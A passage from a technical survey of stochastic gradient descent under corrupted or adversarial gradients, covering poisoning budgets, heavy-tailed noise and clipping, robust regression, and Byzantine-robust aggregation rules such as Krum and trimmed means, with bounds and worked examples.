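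In *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026) describe a family of methods between these extremes, with bounds of order LD²/T^(1+s) + T^s δ. Users can choose any s from 0 to 1 to match the degree of acceleration to the accuracy of the gradients. They also use the accumulation result to explain why accelerated methods need much larger mini-batches. Most neural network training uses a simpler kind of momentum, a running average with fixed weights, which need not make errors build up. In the w²/2 example, a constant unit error leads to a displacement of 1 with or without this momentum.

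When the errors come from an unfinished computation, bias can sometimes be turned into random noise. Gasnikov and colleagues describe a method that starts from a coarse approximation of the gradient and adds corrections between neighbouring levels of accuracy. It chooses at random which corrections to compute, picking the fine ones rarely because they take more computation, and weights them so that the estimate has the right average. If halving the error of a gradient more than quadruples the computation it needs, solving the entire problem this way takes about as much computation as one gradient at the final accuracy. The method works only because the user controls the source of the error.

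### A budget of about √T corrupted steps

An attacker may be able to interfere only now and then. In that case a limit on each error is less informative than a limit on their sum. Wang, Mianjy and Arora (2021), in *Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks*, define a poisoned oracle, which returns an honest random gradient plus an arbitrary error e_t of length at most B. For a convex loss, with w confined to a ball of radius D around the origin, they prove that

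E[F(w̄)] − F(w*) ≤ 5D(G + B)/(2√T) + 2DΣ‖e_t‖/T,

where w̄ is the average of all the w_t. The proof follows the cross term, and the factor 2D is there because two points in the ball can be that far apart. The poisoner they have in mind sees the clean data but not SGD's random choices. The bound does not depend on this restriction, since it already assumes the worst direction at every step.

The theorem covers poisoned data as well as tampered gradients. Wang and colleagues show that, for linear predictors, perturbing an example's input changes its gradient by at most a constant times the size of the perturbation.

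They also prove that no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. The straight-line loss from the previous section shows why. Its slope is either δ or −δ, and w lies between −1 and 1. If an adversary adds minus the slope at every step, the average observed gradient is zero in both cases, so the algorithm learns nothing about the slope. For at least one of the two losses, its expected excess loss is then at least δ, which equals Σ‖e_t‖/T because each error has length δ. The adversary does not need to know w. For convex losses on a bounded set, a constant error can therefore do about as much harm, in the worst case, as errors chosen in response to w.

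Without corruption, the bound is of order DG/√T, and the corruption term stays within that order as long as Σ‖e_t‖ is at most about G√T. In a run of a million steps, an adversary could thus replace about 1,000 gradients with others of ordinary length without changing the convergence rate, though the constant in the bound would be larger. This limit on total error grows only as the square root of the number of steps, so the tolerable share of corrupted steps falls from 1% at 10,000 steps to 0.1% at a million. If an adversary adds errors of length G to 1% of the steps however long training lasts, the bound never falls below 0.02DG.

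A bias of G/1000 at each of the million steps uses up the same budget and would be much harder to detect than 1,000 gradients pointing the wrong way.

The size of the budget also has a geometric meaning. With the usual learning rate, D/(G√T), a step with a gradient of length G moves w by D/√T, so it takes √T such steps to move w by D, which is enough to undo all the progress made since the start. The uncorrupted steps can recover that progress if enough of them remain.

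That is why the theorem concerns the average w̄. If the 1,000 corrupted steps come at the end, the average hardly changes, but the final w may be as far from the optimum as it was at the start. Engineers usually keep the final w, or one close to it. Letting the learning rate fall to zero protects the final w from late attacks. If the rate declines linearly from the same initial value, the last 1,000 steps together can move w by only about 0.0005D.

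A low average loss is also compatible with bad behaviour on rare inputs, so a backdoor can fit within the budget.

Experiments by Wang and colleagues agreed with the theorem. They trained a linear classifier of handwritten digits on 500 to 60,000 poisoned examples, and the excess loss fell with more data and rose with more corruption. They saw the curves change shape at a total corruption of about 250, close to the square root of 60,000.

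### Poisoned data and the width of a network

The theorem on poisoned oracles requires a convex loss, but Wang and colleagues also prove guarantees for two-layer neural networks. These assume that the clean examples of the two classes are separable by a margin, in a sense that depends on the network's random initial weights. If individual changes to the inputs can be fairly large, the guarantees allow the total change to grow only like the square root of the number of examples. The number of randomly flipped labels they allow also grows roughly like that square root.

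The total change to the training examples can be much larger without doing harm if each change is very small. The loss on the poisoned examples is then at least a fixed fraction of the loss on the clean ones, so training that drives the poisoned loss to zero also drives the clean loss to zero. The harm shrinks with the loss, much as it does with a relative error.

All these guarantees require the network to be wide enough, as is usual in this kind of theory, but also not too wide. Wang and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, using convolutional networks with widths from 10 to 100,000. Wider networks were always more accurate on clean data, but on poisoned data accuracy rose with width, levelled off and then fell.

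The experiments are better evidence for this effect than the theory is. The theory gives only a sufficient condition, so its upper limit on width may mean only that the proof does not work for wider networks. Wang and colleagues leave open whether SGD must fail on extremely wide networks.

### When nothing keeps w close to the optimum

People who train neural networks rarely confine w to a ball. Without that constraint, an error does harm directly and also moves w farther away, which makes the cross term of later errors larger. The errors can push w out by up to ηΣ‖e_t‖, so the total damage can grow with the square of the total error.

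*Subgradient Methods for Nonsmooth Convex Functions with Adversarial Errors*, which limits the sum of the squared errors, confirms that this can happen. With G = 1 and a starting distance of 1, a limit of 2,500 over 10,000 steps is enough to cancel a quarter of the gradients. For some loss, standard SGD with averaging then ends at least 3.1 above the minimum, although a starting point at that distance can be at most 1 above it. The paper also gives learning rates that guarantee an excess loss of about 0.5 under the same limit, which is close to the best possible for a broad class of methods. These rates are lower than usual early in the run and can be higher than usual near its end, probably because an early displacement makes all later errors more damaging.

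Other algorithms are even more fragile. The best learning rate for SGD depends on D, which is usually unknown. Some methods do without D by letting w move exponentially fast while the gradients keep pointing the same way. Zhang and Cutkosky (2025), in *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, ran one of these methods on the loss |w − 1| for 400 steps and reversed the sign of 20 gradients, from step 300 to step 319. Although w had plenty of time to settle first, it moved away from 1 exponentially fast. With SGD at a fixed learning rate of 1/20, the same 20 reversed gradients would move w by at most 1.

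Zhang and Cutkosky repaired the method in two ways. They clip every gradient to length G, which limits the damage from a single step, and they add a penalty that grows as w moves away from its starting point at zero. They state their result in terms of regret, the sum of ⟨∇F(w_t), w_t − w*⟩ over all steps. For a convex loss, regret divided by T is at least the average excess loss. Apart from logarithmic factors and a small constant, the repaired method has a regret of at most order

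‖w*‖G(√T + k),

where k can be either the number of corrupted steps or the total length of the errors divided by G. Dividing by T gives nearly the same bound as the theorem of Wang and colleagues. But the distance D, which the user had to know, has become ‖w*‖, which the user does not need to know. Up to √T corrupted steps are again free in terms of the rate, and a lower bound shows that the dependence on k is unavoidable.

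If w* is zero, the regret is at most a small constant, whatever the corruption. A user with a safe default model can therefore set it as the origin, and even a heavily corrupted run will do little worse than the default. The method requires G as an input. Without it, Zhang and Cutkosky's bound has an extra term of order (‖w*‖² + G²)k, because the algorithm can no longer determine whether a large gradient is corrupted.

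### Choosing a learning rate against an adversary

Against an adversary with a limited budget, the best learning rate also depends on when the errors come.

Chang, Nabiei and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Descent*, study this choice for losses that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, ‖∇F(w)‖² ≥ 2μ(F(w) − F(w*)). Under this condition, the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its minimum. Some losses that are not convex satisfy it too. Combining it with the inequality for smooth losses gives

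F(w_{t+1}) − F(w*) ≤ (1 − ημ)(F(w_t) − F(w*)) + (η/2)‖e_t‖².

A high learning rate thus makes each error more harmful at first but also speeds up recovery. Suppose μ = 1 and the adversary makes a single error of length 10. At a learning rate of 0.1, the error adds up to 5 to the excess loss, but at most 0.00013 remains after 100 steps. At a learning rate of 0.01, it adds at most 0.5, but up to 0.18 may remain after 100 steps. The high rate is better if the error comes early but worse if it comes on the last step. Chang and colleagues derive a worst-case bound and use it to guide the choice of the whole sequence of learning rates.

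Wang and Tan (2024), in *A Mirror Descent-Based Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Distributed Gradient Descent*, combine high and low learning rates in a single run. They consider gradients from several machines, a strongly convex loss, and a fixed budget for the total corruption. One schedule makes the starting error vanish exponentially fast, but leaves a corruption term proportional to the budget. Another spreads the corruption over the run, which shrinks the corruption term like 1/√T but reduces the starting error only like 1/T². Wang and Tan begin with the first schedule and switch to the second at a time they calculate in advance.

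## Rare but huge errors: heavy tails, outliers and gradient clipping

The budget of about √T corrupted steps holds only if the corrupted gradients are of ordinary length. If they can be arbitrarily long, a single step can undo much of a run. With the loss w²/2 again, a learning rate of 0.1 and w at 0.01, close to the optimum at 0, one error of length 10,000 moves w about 1,000 away. SGD then needs about 110 exact steps to get back to 0.01.

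An adversary can send such an error on purpose, but honest sampling can also produce one.

### Noise with infinite variance

A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. The theory usually assumes that the error e satisfies E‖e‖^p ≤ σ^p for some 1 < p ≤ 2. At p = 2, this is the finite-variance assumption of the classical proofs. If the condition holds only for p below 2, the variance is infinite, even though the error still has mean zero.

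For example, suppose that errors have random signs and that their length exceeds x with probability 1/x^1.5 for every x above 1. The longest of a million such errors is typically about 10,000, which is ten times the typical size of the sum of a million random errors of ±1.

Schaipp and colleagues cite measurements in which transformers trained on language had heavier-tailed gradients than convolutional networks trained on images. They also cite proofs that heavy tails can arise even in linear regression on Gaussian data, because the noise depends on w. A larger mini-batch may not remove heavy tails. If the gradients follow a stable distribution, a standard model of heavy tails, the average of a mini-batch has the same kind of distribution as a single gradient, so its variance is still infinite.

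The classical theorem fails at the first step when the gradient noise has infinite variance. *Can SGD Handle Heavy-Tailed Noise?* (Fatkhullin, Hübler and Lan, 2025) describes the standard example, in which SGD on w²/2 starts at the optimum. After one step w = −ηe, where η is the learning rate and e is the gradient noise. The expected loss is then η²E[e²]/2, which is infinite for any fixed η.

A typical run can still succeed when the expected squared distance to the optimum is infinite. Fatkhullin and colleagues instead analyze the expected p-th power of the distance, which stays finite. For a convex loss on a bounded set, they prove that plain SGD reaches an expected excess loss of order DG/T^((p−1)/p) after T steps, where G^p now bounds the p-th moment of the whole gradient. No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. At p = 2 the rate is the familiar 1/√T. At p = 1.5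 it is T^(−1/3), so making the bound ten times smaller takes a thousand times as many steps.

Plain SGD is unreliable. Fatkhullin and colleagues show that, for p = 1.5, the number of steps it needs to keep the chance of a bad result to at most δ grows almost like 1/δ². Reducing that chance from 10% to 1% therefore takes almost a hundred times as many steps. For methods that clip or normalise the gradients, the number of steps grows only as a power of log(1/δ). These methods also need fewer steps on smooth non-convex losses. At p = 1.5, they take of order ε⁻⁵ steps to reach a gradient of length ε, compared with ε⁻⁶ for plain SGD.

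Adding momentum or using Adam does not remove the problem. Yamada, Sato and Iiduka (2026), in *Vanilla SGD with Momentum Survives Heavy-Tailed Noise*, proved that SGD with momentum converges, but at slower rates than the best clipped methods. According to work cited in *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026), Adam can also converge poorly in an unlucky run, and clipping fixes this.

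### What clipping does

Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a threshold λ to length λ and keeps its direction:

clip(g, λ) = g × min{1, λ/‖g‖}.

No single gradient can then move w farther than ηλ. In the opening example, a threshold of 10 reduces the jump from 1,000 to 1, and SGD recovers in 44 steps.

The price is a bias. Suppose the loss is w²/2 and the error is −1 with probability 99% and +99 with probability 1%. The mean is zero, but clipping at 10 shortens only the rare large gradients. SGD then settles where

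0.99(w − 1) + 0.01 × 10 = 0,

which is at w ≈ 0.9 instead of 0. At a learning rate of 0.1 this is still an improvement, because without clipping w would fluctuate around 0 with a standard deviation of about 2.3. At a learning rate of 0.001 that standard deviation falls to about 0.2, while the clipped method stays near 0.9.

Raising the clipping threshold λ reduces the bias. If the true gradient's norm is at most λ/2, the bias from clipping is at most 2σ^p/λ^(p−1). With p = 1.5, quadrupling λ halves this bound, but it also lets an outlier move the parameters up to four times as far in one step.

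Lowering the threshold in the example moves the resting point towards w = 1. The gradient there is 0 in 99% of steps, so its *median* is zero, although its mean is 1. Schaipp and colleagues found that this link with the median is general. The mean of a set of gradients is the vector m that minimises the average of ‖m − g‖², and a median minimises the average of ‖m − g‖. They estimate m during training by a standard iterative method that processes one gradient at a time. For the mean, the method turns out to be ordinary momentum. For the median it is

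m ← m + clip(g − m, τ),

so each new gradient can move the estimate by at most τ. Restarting m from zero at every step gives ordinary clipping.

This helps explain both the robustness and the bias. An adversary can move the mean as far as they like by corrupting a single value, whereas the median stays within the range of the good values as long as those are the majority. But the median equals the mean only if the noise is suitably symmetric.

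In experiments by Schaipp and colleagues with very heavy-tailed noise, SGD with the median of five gradients reached the lowest loss, while SGD with their mean failed to converge. Clipping the difference g − m also worked far better than clipping g itself. The results were less clear on real language tasks, where clipping the difference beat SGD with momentum on two of three tasks but did worse than ordinary clipping on one of them and did not match Adam.

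### When an adversary replaces q gradients

Early guarantees for clipping covered heavy-tailed random noise without an adversary. *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (2026) traces them from a 2020 result by Zhang and colleagues, which holds on average over runs, to 2023 results that hold with high probability. In October 2026, Jiang, Bai and Li added an adversary in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped SGD with Linear Decay*.

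Their theorem concerns a smooth convex loss and a starting point within a known distance R of the optimum. The honest gradients are unbiased, and their noise satisfies E‖e‖^p ≤ σ^p. After seeing an honest gradient, the adversary may replace it with any vector, but at most q times in T steps. SGD clips every gradient it receives and lowers the learning rate linearly from η to η/T. For a failure probability δ, set ℓ = log(8/δ) and choose

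λ = max{4LR, σ(T/(ℓ+q))^(1/p)} and η = R/(128λ(ℓ+q)).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final w has

F(w) − F(w*) ≤ 1024 LR²(ℓ+q)/T + 256 σR((ℓ+q)/T)^((p−1)/p).

Nothing has to confine w to a ball, since the proof shows that w stays within 2R of the optimum with the same probability.

The formula for λ balances the bias from clipping, which falls as λ rises, against errors that grow with λ. Over the whole run, the bias adds up to at most 2Tσ^p/λ^(p−1). The q replaced gradients add an error of at most 2λq, because clipping limits both the original gradient and its replacement to length λ. Random fluctuations add an error of order λℓ. The total is smallest, up to a constant, when λ is about σ(T/(ℓ+q))^(1/p).

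Because the adversary sees the gradients before choosing which to replace, the ones it leaves untouched may be biased. For example, if it replaces every gradient that points left, the remaining honest gradients all point right. In their proof, Jiang, Bai and Li therefore apply the mean-zero argument to all T honest gradients, including those that SGD never receives, and count each replacement as a separate error.

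Suppose p = 2, T = 1,000,000 and δ = 1%, so ℓ ≈ 6.7. Without an adversary, the factor √((ℓ+q)/T) in the statistical term (the one with σ) is 0.0026. If the adversary replaces 1% of the gradients, q is 10,000 and the factor is 0.100, about 39 times as large. The threshold falls from about 387σ to 10σ, assuming 4LR is smaller than both. For heavier tails, the factors are as follows.

| Finite moment p | No replacements | 1% replaced | Increase |
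|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0026 | 0.100 | 39-fold |
| 1.5 | 0.019 | 0.22 | 11-fold |
| 1.2 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 3.4-fold |

The increase is smaller for heavier tails only because the bound is already poor without an adversary.

These figures leave out the constants, which are large. With 1% of the gradients replaced, the first term of the bound alone is about 10LR², while smoothness already guarantees an excess loss of at most LR²/2 at the start. In a run of a million steps, the bound can improve on the starting point only if q is below about 480. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how the damage grows, but not for predicting its size in a given run. The user also has to know q, R, L, σ and p in advance to set the threshold and the learning rate.

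### How an adversary can hide in the tail

When uncorrupted gradients have bounded length, k corrupted steps add a term of order k/T to the error, so about 1,000 of them do not noticeably increase the error in a run of a million steps. Here the added term is of order √(q/T) at p = 2, and the statistical term grows noticeably once q exceeds ℓ, which is about 7.

A few rare gradients can account for much of the average. If the honest gradients have variance σ², a fraction q/T of them can have length about σ√(T/q) and together contribute q/T × σ√(T/q) = σ√(q/T) to the mean gradient. An adversary who removes them changes the mean by that amount. If no honest gradient is longer than G, removing q of them changes the mean by at most Gq/T.

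Jiang, Bai and Li turn this into a lower bound that applies to every algorithm. They take two losses with optima at R and −R and start at 0. Most honest gradients are the same for both losses, so they reveal nothing about which one it is. A gradient contains information only with probability q/(2T), and it is then large enough to give the right average. The expected number of informative gradients in the run is q/2, and with probability at least one half there are no more than q. In that case the adversary replaces all of them with the usual uninformative value, and the algorithm receives exactly the same gradients for both losses. For at least one loss, its excess loss is then, with probability at least 1/4, at least

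(R/2) × min{LR, (σ/2)(q/(2T))^((p−1)/p)}.

This matches the growth of the statistical term in the upper bound, although the constants differ by a factor of more than a thousand. With p = 2 and 1% replacements, the informative gradients appear about once in 200 steps and deviate by about 7σ. The replacements look ordinary, so no outlier filter could find them. A defence that discards 7σ gradients as suspicious would help the adversary by removing informative gradients.

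### Normalised steps and moving thresholds

A fixed clipping threshold is hard to choose if the gradients shrink during training, because a length that is normal at the start may be extreme near the end. Normalisation needs no threshold because it divides every gradient by its own length, so every step has length η.

Turan, Uribe and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness of the Normalized Subgradient Method with Randomly Corrupted Subgradients*, assume that each gradient is corrupted with probability ρ and otherwise exact. Against plain gradient descent, an adversary can make up for a small ρ by sending longer vectors. With normalised steps, a corrupted gradient can move w away from the optimum by at most η. If the loss curves upward at a rate of at least μ in every direction, an exact gradient moves w towards the optimum by about ημ/L or more. On average w makes progress as long as

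(1 − ρ)μ/L > ρ, or equivalently ρ < 1/(1 + L/μ).

For a perfectly round bowl, L = μ and the method tolerates any ρ below 50%. If the steepest direction curves 99 times as much as the flattest, the guarantee holds only for ρ below 1%. The proof does not cover ordinary sampling noise. In the earlier example, where the error is usually −1 and rarely +99, a normalised step uses only the sign of the gradient, so normalised steps would also lead to w = 1.

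Quantile clipping sets the threshold from the gradients themselves. Merad and Gaïffas (2024), in *Robust Stochastic Optimization via Gradient Quantile Clipping*, also assume that each gradient is corrupted with probability ρ, but they add heavy-tailed noise to the uncorrupted ones. Their preferred threshold is the 1 − ρ quantile of the lengths of uncorrupted gradients at the current w, so at ρ = 5% it clips the longest 5% of them. They can't observe this quantile directly, so in practice they estimate it from the lengths of recent gradients.

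For losses that curve upward in every direction, w settles into random fluctuations near the optimum, at a typical distance of order ρ^((p−1)/p). The exponent is the same as in the theorem on q replacements. The guarantee holds only for small ρ. At p = 2, the largest permitted ρ is of order μ²/(L + A)², where A measures how fast the noise grows with the distance from the optimum. If L is ten times μ, this is at most 1%, ignoring constants. The guarantee also assumes that the adversary can't choose which gradients to corrupt, and Merad and Gaïffas note that their model excludes the targeted removal of uncorrupted ones.

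*Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) uses quantiles of the loss instead, on the principle that examples with a small loss are more likely to be reliable.

### The same share of outliers, with and without knowledge

In linear regression, the tolerable share of outliers depends heavily on whether they can react to the data. Each data point consists of a feature vector x and a label y, and an honest label is y = ⟨x, w*⟩, possibly with some noise. With squared error, the gradient is proportional to the misfit y − ⟨x, w⟩, so a label that is wrong by a million causes an enormous step. With absolute error |y − ⟨x, w⟩|, the step is

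w ← w + η × sign(y − ⟨x, w⟩) × x.

Only the sign of the misfit matters, so the loss itself limits the influence of a bad label.

Pesme and Flammarion (2020), in *Online Robust Regression via SGD on the ℓ1 loss*, proved that averaged SGD with this step recovers w* under *any* rate of oblivious outliers below 100%. The outliers may have almost any distribution, but they must be independent of x and of the ordinary noise. At w*, the average step is then

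E[sign(noise + outlier) × x] = E[sign(noise + outlier)] × E[x] = 0,

because the features have mean zero. Even if every outlier is positive, the errors it causes in the gradient point in random directions and cancel. In effect, oblivious outliers in the labels are random noise.

That is why the result doesn't conflict with the earlier example, in which oblivious errors in half or more of the gradients made the optimum impossible to identify. In that example the errors could have a non-zero mean. The same problem would arise here if the model had a constant term, because outliers that all pointed upward could shift that term.

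Outliers still slow learning. The squared prediction error is of order σ²d/((1 − ρ)²n) after n data points, where d is the number of parameters and ρ is the share of outliers. Reaching the same accuracy with 90% outliers takes up to a hundred times as much data as with none. Outliers much smaller than the ordinary noise add little to ρ. In simulations by Pesme and Flammarion with more than half of the labels corrupted, the method was nearly as accurate as least squares fitted to only the clean data. Their proof assumes Gaussian features and Gaussian noise.

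If the outliers may depend on the data, the limit falls to 50%. *Stochastic Gradient Descent for Streaming Linear and Rectified Linear Systems* (Jeong, Needell and Rebrova, 2024) studies a model in which the labels to corrupt are selected at random, as in the oblivious case, but an adversary who sees x and knows w* chooses the false values. An adversary who reverses the sign of half the labels makes the data fit w* and −w* equally well, so no method can reliably recover w* at a 50% corruption rate. Below that rate, SGD on absolute error recovers w*.

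When the uncorrupted labels are exact, each one moves w towards w* on average. A very large oblivious outlier that is equally likely to be positive or negative makes the step random, so its average effect is zero. The worst data-dependent label reverses the step. Average progress is therefore 1 − ρ times its uncorrupted value in the oblivious case and 1 − 2ρ times that value in the data-dependent case.

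| Share of corrupted labels ρ | Progress with oblivious outliers | Progress with the worst data-dependent outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 80% |
| 40% | 60% | 20% |
| 60% | 40% | −20% |
| 90% | 10% | −80% |

Jeong and colleagues also prove that shrinking the learning rate exponentially gives almost exponential convergence, provided the remaining labels are exact. If those labels contain ordinary noise, data-dependent outliers leave an error floor. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, show that in this noisy case minimising absolute error guarantees only an error of order σρ, however much data there is.

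With a single parameter, a simple method reduces this floor by keeping only data points with large x, where a false label distorts the estimated slope less. The error then shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. With a million data points and 10% false labels, it falls only about threefold, ignoring constant factors. With many parameters, the known method for achieving this reduction has to search every direction, and Diakonikolas and colleagues give strong evidence that no fast algorithm can achieve it.

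In all these regression results, the adversary can change only labels selected at random. According to Jeong and colleagues, it is still unknown what share of corrupted labels a streaming method such as SGD could tolerate if the adversary chose which labels to corrupt after inspecting the whole data set.

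## When some machines lie: robust averaging of gradients from 2017 onwards

Clipping and normalisation process one gradient at a time. In large training runs, many machines compute gradients at the same w, so a defence can also compare these gradients with each other.

In the standard setup, a central server holds w and sends it to n workers at every step. Each honest worker draws a mini-batch, computes its gradient and sends it back. The server combines the n reports into one vector and uses it to update w. Up to b of the workers are Byzantine, or liars for short, and α = b/n is their share. A liar may also be a machine with a software bug. In the theory, the liars may know everything, including the honest gradients and the server's program, and may coordinate their reports. The server is honest but doesn't know which workers lie.

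### One liar controls any average

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single liar is enough to defeat the plain average. Suppose the server computes any weighted sum of the reports,

F = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λ_n x_n,

where x_i is the report of worker i and no weight is zero. Let U be any vector the liar would like the server to use. If the liar is worker n and sends

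x_n = (U − λ₁x₁ − … − λ_{n−1}x_{n−1})/λ_n,

the honest terms cancel and F = U. For the plain average every weight is 1/n, so the liar sends nU minus the sum of the other reports. The server could stop this by giving the liar a weight of zero, but it would have to know who the liar is.

Even a crude false report can do a lot of damage when gradients are averaged. Suppose a model has one parameter and four honest workers report gradients of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.05. If a fifth worker reports −20, the mean of all five is −3.16 and the step goes the wrong way. The median is 1.0, and no report from the fifth worker can move it outside the range from 1.0 to 1.1.

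### Four rules that replace the average

Gradients are vectors, and the median of a list of numbers has several counterparts for vectors.

The **coordinate-wise median** treats each parameter separately. For each one, the server takes the median of the n reported values.

The **trimmed mean** also works parameter by parameter. The server sorts the n values, discards the b largest and the b smallest, and averages the remaining n − 2b. In the example, it discards −20 and 1.2 and gets 1.0.

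The **geometric median** is the vector y with the smallest sum of distances ‖y − x₁‖ + … + ‖y − x_n‖. Every report pulls y towards itself with the same force, however far away it is, so a report of −20 million has no more influence than a report of −20. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) divides the reports into batches, averages each batch, and takes the geometric median of the averages. Each lying machine can spoil only one batch, so if b machines lie and there are more than 2b batches, most batches are clean. Averaging within each batch reduces the noise in the honest reports.

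**Krum** selects one of the reports. Blanchard and colleagues show that two liars can defeat the simpler rule of selecting the report with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. In the example, one liar has moved the mean of the five reports to −3.16. If a sixth worker also lies and reports −3.16, the mean of all six is still −3.16. The report nearest the overall mean always has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the server selects the second liar's report.

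Krum prevents this by leaving distant reports out of the comparison:

1. For each report, find the n − b − 2 other reports closest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances to these neighbours to get a score.
3. Use the report with the lowest score as the gradient.

With the original five reports and b = 1, each report has two neighbours. The score of −20 is about 878, while 1.0 and 1.1 tie at 0.02, and the server breaks the tie by worker number. (Blanchard and colleagues named the rule after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire.)

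Krum computes the distance between every pair of the n reports, so its running time grows like n². A more thorough method would examine every group of n − b reports and pick the tightest one. With 100 workers, 10 of them corrupted, there are about 17 trillion such groups.

The original guarantee for Krum also limits the noise in honest gradients. With 100 workers and 10 liars, the typical error of an honest gradient must be less than about 1/21 of the length of the true gradient. The true gradient shrinks to zero near the optimum, so this condition eventually fails unless the mini-batches keep growing.

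Krum also uses only one worker's gradient, so it loses the benefit of averaging over many workers. A variant called MultiKrum averages the reports with the lowest scores. In the example, the four lowest-scoring reports average to exactly the honest mean, 1.05. Engineers have long preferred MultiKrum. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) prove guarantees for it that are never worse than those for Krum.

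### How close a rule gets to the honest average

Early papers analysed each rule separately. According to *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026), general conditions that cover many rules at once have since replaced these analyses. A widely used one comes from Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*. A rule A is (b, κ)-robust if, for any vectors x₁, …, x_n and any group S of n − b of them,

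‖A(x₁, …, x_n) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ × (average of ‖x_i − x̄_S‖² over S),

where x̄_S is the mean of the group. The condition covers every group because any n − b of the workers might be the honest ones. The right-hand side is the spread of the honest reports times the robustness coefficient κ. A smaller κ is better, and at κ = 0 the rule would always return the exact honest average.

No rule can reach κ = 0 if there are any liars. Allouah and colleagues prove that

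κ ≥ b/(n − 2b).

In an example with 100 workers, 10 of them liars, 90 reports are 0 and 10 are 1. If the liars sent the ones, the honest reports are all 0, so their variance is zero and the rule has to return exactly 0. If the liars instead sent ten of the zeros, the honest reports are 80 zeros and 10 ones, with a mean of 1/9 and a variance of about 0.099. The rule receives the same 100 numbers and still returns 0, so its squared error is 1/81, or 0.125 times the honest variance. With 40 liars, the same argument gives κ ≥ 2.

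The argument also explains why the rule fails once half the machines lie. With 50 liars, suppose that 50 reports are 0 and 50 are 1. The rule must return 0 if the zeros are honest and 1 if the ones are honest, but it can't return both. The liars can produce plausible reports by running the honest algorithm on data with a different optimum, so the server can't tell from the reports which half is honest. It could find out with a clean data set of its own, but *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) points out that such a data set is often unavailable.

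Some rules tolerate liars only up to slightly less than half of the workers. The original Krum tolerates at most 48 liars among 100 workers, and *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) raises this to 49 with a small change to the algorithm. However, a guarantee that close to the limit is of little use, because with 49 liars κ is at least 24.5 for every rule.

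The table below gives proven upper bounds on κ for 100 workers. The figures for Krum and MultiKrum follow from the bounds of Bareilles and colleagues, and the others from those of Allouah and colleagues. The true coefficients may be lower.

| Rule | 10 liars | 40 liars |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any rule | 0.125 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.84 | 36 |
| MultiKrum, averaging n − b reports | 2.6 | 17.3 |
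| Geometric median | 5.1 | 36 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 5.1 | 36 |
| Krum | 6.6 | 17.5 |

The trimmed mean has the best guarantee when liars are rare, because it discards few reports and averages the rest. Its κ shrinks to zero along with the share of liars, unlike the κ of both medians and of Krum. Suppose that 50 honest workers report −1 and 50 report +1, so the honest mean is 0 and the variance is 1. A single liar who reports +1 creates a majority, and all three rules then return +1. This is a full standard deviation from the honest mean, so their κ is at least 1, although the lower limit for one liar among 101 workers is only 1/99.

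Allouah and colleagues fixed this by adding a step before the rule is applied. The server replaces each report with the average of the n − b reports closest to it, including itself. These averages lie closer together than the original reports, and the κ of the medians and of Krum then falls to order b/n, which is the best possible.

A rule with a low κ can still have a large error when the model has many parameters, because the honest spread in the definition adds up the variance of all of them. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) uses a stricter measure, the largest variance in any single direction. If this is σ², the best possible error is of order σ√α. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean can have an error of order σ√(αd), where d is the number of parameters, which is a thousand times larger for a model with a million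 parameters. The paper proposes other rules that achieve the better rate.

### The error floor of memoryless rules

A robust rule limits the error that dishonest workers can cause, however large the gradients they send. If the honest workers draw from the same data and each honest gradient has variance σ², the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average is at most about κσ². This is an absolute error, so the bound for absolute errors applies and gives an error floor of order κσ² for the squared gradient norm.

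Running longer or lowering the learning rate does not remove this floor. Ruan and colleagues prove that, without momentum, SGD with robust aggregation cannot in general avoid a floor of this order. They also cite a 2021 result by Sai Praneeth Karimireddy and colleagues that a method has a worst-case error of order ασ² if its output doesn't depend on which worker computed which gradient at each step.

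Improving on this requires some memory of each worker's earlier gradients. The workers can store it themselves. Ruan and colleagues prove that the error floor from noise disappears if every honest worker sends a running average of its gradients (momentum). Alternatively, the server can record what each worker sent, which would expose a worker that persistently lies. Random errors of size 1 typically sum to only about 100 over 10,000 steps, so a worker that always pushes in the same direction would have to limit its average push to 0.01 to keep its total that low.

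### Using each worker's history

Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, turned this into an algorithm for convex losses. They assume that w stays within a distance D of its starting point w₁ and that no honest gradient is ever more than V away from the true one. For each worker i, the server keeps two running sums over all steps so far:

B_i = sum of the gradients g_{t,i} that worker i has sent

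A_i = sum of ⟨g_{t,i}, w_t − w₁⟩.

At every step, the server compares each worker's sums with a median over all workers. It permanently excludes a worker whose B_i is more than about V√T from the median, or whose A_i is more than about DV√T from it. It also excludes any worker whose latest gradient is more than 4V from a typical one. The server then adds up the remaining workers' gradients, divides by n, and takes a step.

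The reason for having two sums lies in the cross term. Let e_{t,i} be the error in the gradient from worker i at step t. The harm that this worker does over the run depends on the sum of ⟨e_{t,i}, w_t − w*⟩, which the server can't check because it doesn't know w*. But w_t − w* is the same as (w_t − w₁) + (w₁ − w*), so the sum splits into

Σ⟨e_{t,i}, w_t − w₁⟩ + ⟨Σe_{t,i}, w₁ − w*⟩.

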